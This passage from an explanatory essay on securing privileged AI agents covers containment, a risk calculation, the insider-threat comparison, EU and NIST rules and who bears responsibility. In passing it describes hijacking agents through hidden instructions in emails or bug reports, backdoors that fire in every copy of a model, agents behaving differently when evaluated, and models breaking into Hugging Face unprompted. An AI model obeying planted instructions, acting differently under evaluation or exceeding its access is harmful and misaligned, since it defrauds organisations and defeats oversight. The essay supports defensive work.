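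Waiting also leaves more defensive work to people. The Frontier Model Forum lists threat detection, vulnerability scanning and finding the causes of faults among the security tasks where agents show promise. Speed matters because criminal intruders can move beyond the first system they reach in under half an hour, according to a security firm's figures cited by the FBI. An agent could isolate an infected machine much faster than that.

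Isolating a machine requires privileged access, but staff can reconnect it afterwards. A hijacked agent could still try to isolate the whole network, so the operator should limit how many machines the agent can disconnect without approval. Permission to delete files or rewrite firewall rules would be much harder to justify.

### What the organisation can afford to lose

A simple calculation shows why containment matters so much. Let B be the yearly benefit of giving an agent access, C the yearly cost of its controls, p the chance of a serious compromise in a year and L the resulting loss. On average, the access is worthwhile if

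B − C > p × L.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices saves £60,000 a year and its controls cost £10,000. If payment limits keep the loss from a compromise to £100,000, the agent is worthwhile unless the yearly chance of compromise exceeds 50%. If the agent can empty an account holding £10 million, that threshold falls to 0.5%.

An operator would struggle to show that the risk is below 0.5%. Being 95% confident would take about 600 years of agent use without a compromise, even if every compromise were detected. Running 600 agents for one year wouldn't be equivalent, because agents that share a model may all fail together. By contrast, the operator can enforce a payment limit in ordinary software and test it in an afternoon.

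This supports the agencies' preference for containment, but also supports giving agents some privileged access now where the possible loss is small and mostly recoverable. The calculation has to include losses to customers and other outsiders. An organisation should also refuse a risk that could ruin it, even if the average result looks favourable.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

The six agencies and the Frontier Model Forum both compare agents with insider threats, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately hold. The comparison is useful because organisations already know how to limit trusted people without knowing which of them might misuse their access. A bank, for example, authorises one employee to enter a payment and another to release it, without waiting for proof that a clerk is dishonest. Expanding an agent's access in phases is much like a probation period. The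 agencies also suggest giving agents trust scores and lowering the scores after unusual behaviour.

Some controls are easier to apply to agents than to employees. An operator can record every tool call, restore an agent's memory from a backup and run a copy on the same task in a sandbox.

But the agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. One reason is that fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains many employees, while an agent has no job or freedom to lose and the attacker directing it may be anonymous or abroad. Audit logs that can discourage an employee from stealing mainly help investigators after a hijacked agent has acted. Operators should therefore rely more on blocking harmful actions than on the threat of discovery.

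An agent may also be far easier to compromise than an employee. Recruiting an employee usually takes money, pressure or a grievance, and a failed approach may expose the recruiter. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents at almost no cost.

Copies of an agent also share weaknesses that two employees might not. Suppose a fraudulent request has a 1% chance of fooling each of two reviewers. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both 0.01% of the time. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. If half work again, a request with a 1% chance of fooling one copy would fool two copies 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as it would fool two independent reviewers.

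Using models from different companies helps only somewhat, because many attacks that beat one model in the same research also beat others. A backdoor could be worse, since one trigger might activate it in every copy of a model at once.

An agent's good record is also weaker evidence than an employee's. The six agencies note that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A supplier can replace the model overnight while the agent keeps its name and access. After a major model update, an operator should treat the agent as a new recruit and reduce its access until the new version has passed its tests.

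### Advice and practice

Organisations already use agents for more than low-risk work. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities.

NIST's August post is one of the better accounts of everyday practice, partly because NIST has no security product to sell. It draws on public comments and discussions with people in the field. According to the post, people commonly share personal and company passwords with agents. Developers often use long-lived keys because they are the quickest way to get a trial running, and may leave them unprotected in configuration files or logs. Agents also commonly run under the user's own account, which lets them do whatever the user can.

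NIST's account shows that these habits are familiar to specialists, but not how many organisations have them, because it gives no percentages and people who answer a call for comments aren't a random sample. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, similarly describes security leaders struggling to stop over-privileged agents from causing unintended harm.

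Industry surveys, such as the one Surapani and colleagues cite on tracing agents' actions, give more precise numbers, but they deserve caution. Companies that sell identity and monitoring products publish many of them, and alarming results help their sales.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't show how often attackers hijack privileged agents. In both LiteLLM attacks, the attackers stole credentials without needing to influence a model. The NCSC's August advice followed incidents in which models did unsanctioned or unintended things. No attacker directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Cline's case is closer to the hijacking of a privileged agent, because an outsider could take control of its bug-sorting agent through the text of a report.

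There is good public evidence that some agents have too much access, but little that outsiders have secretly used privileged agents to cause serious losses. This is only partly reassuring, because victims may not notice a successful covert compromise.

### Who is responsible?

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. The EU has postponed this and other duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

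According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. So a recruiter's agent that scores CVs would probably count as high-risk. An agent that pays invoices or sorts office mail generally wouldn't, so Article 15 may never apply to many agents with broad access.

Some duties already apply. Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among their staff, and national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report notes that enforcement in practice depends on member states having set up those authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. EU data protection law also requires organisations to secure personal data, whether a person or an agent handles it.

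In the United States, NIST's work on agents is still mostly at the draft or planning stage. It launched a standards initiative in February 2026 to address agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens. These are useful for agents, but they don't specify what an agent should be allowed to do.

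The NCCoE, a NIST cybersecurity centre, is still collecting comments and deciding the scope of a more specific project, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must use instead of AI under a September executive order. Booth (2026) continued NIST's series of posts on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

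NIST also plans security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October, has an outline only for predictive AI and no draft for agents. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their harm, with comments open until 18 December. The October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are finished but voluntary. The mature standards that the six agencies wanted organisations to wait for don't yet exist.

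The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users. Many parties can help prevent an attack, but sharing responsibility doesn't determine who pays when one succeeds. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay a fraudster, the model's developer can blame the deployer for granting broad permissions, the deployer can blame the model for following the instruction, and both can blame the employee who approved the payment. NIST still lists the division of responsibilities as future work, so suppliers and customers have good reason to settle it in their contracts.

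The six agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. In its interim advice, the NCSC also calls on organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operation. Whoever is named needs the authority to refuse or withdraw the agent's access, even when another department depends on the agent's work.
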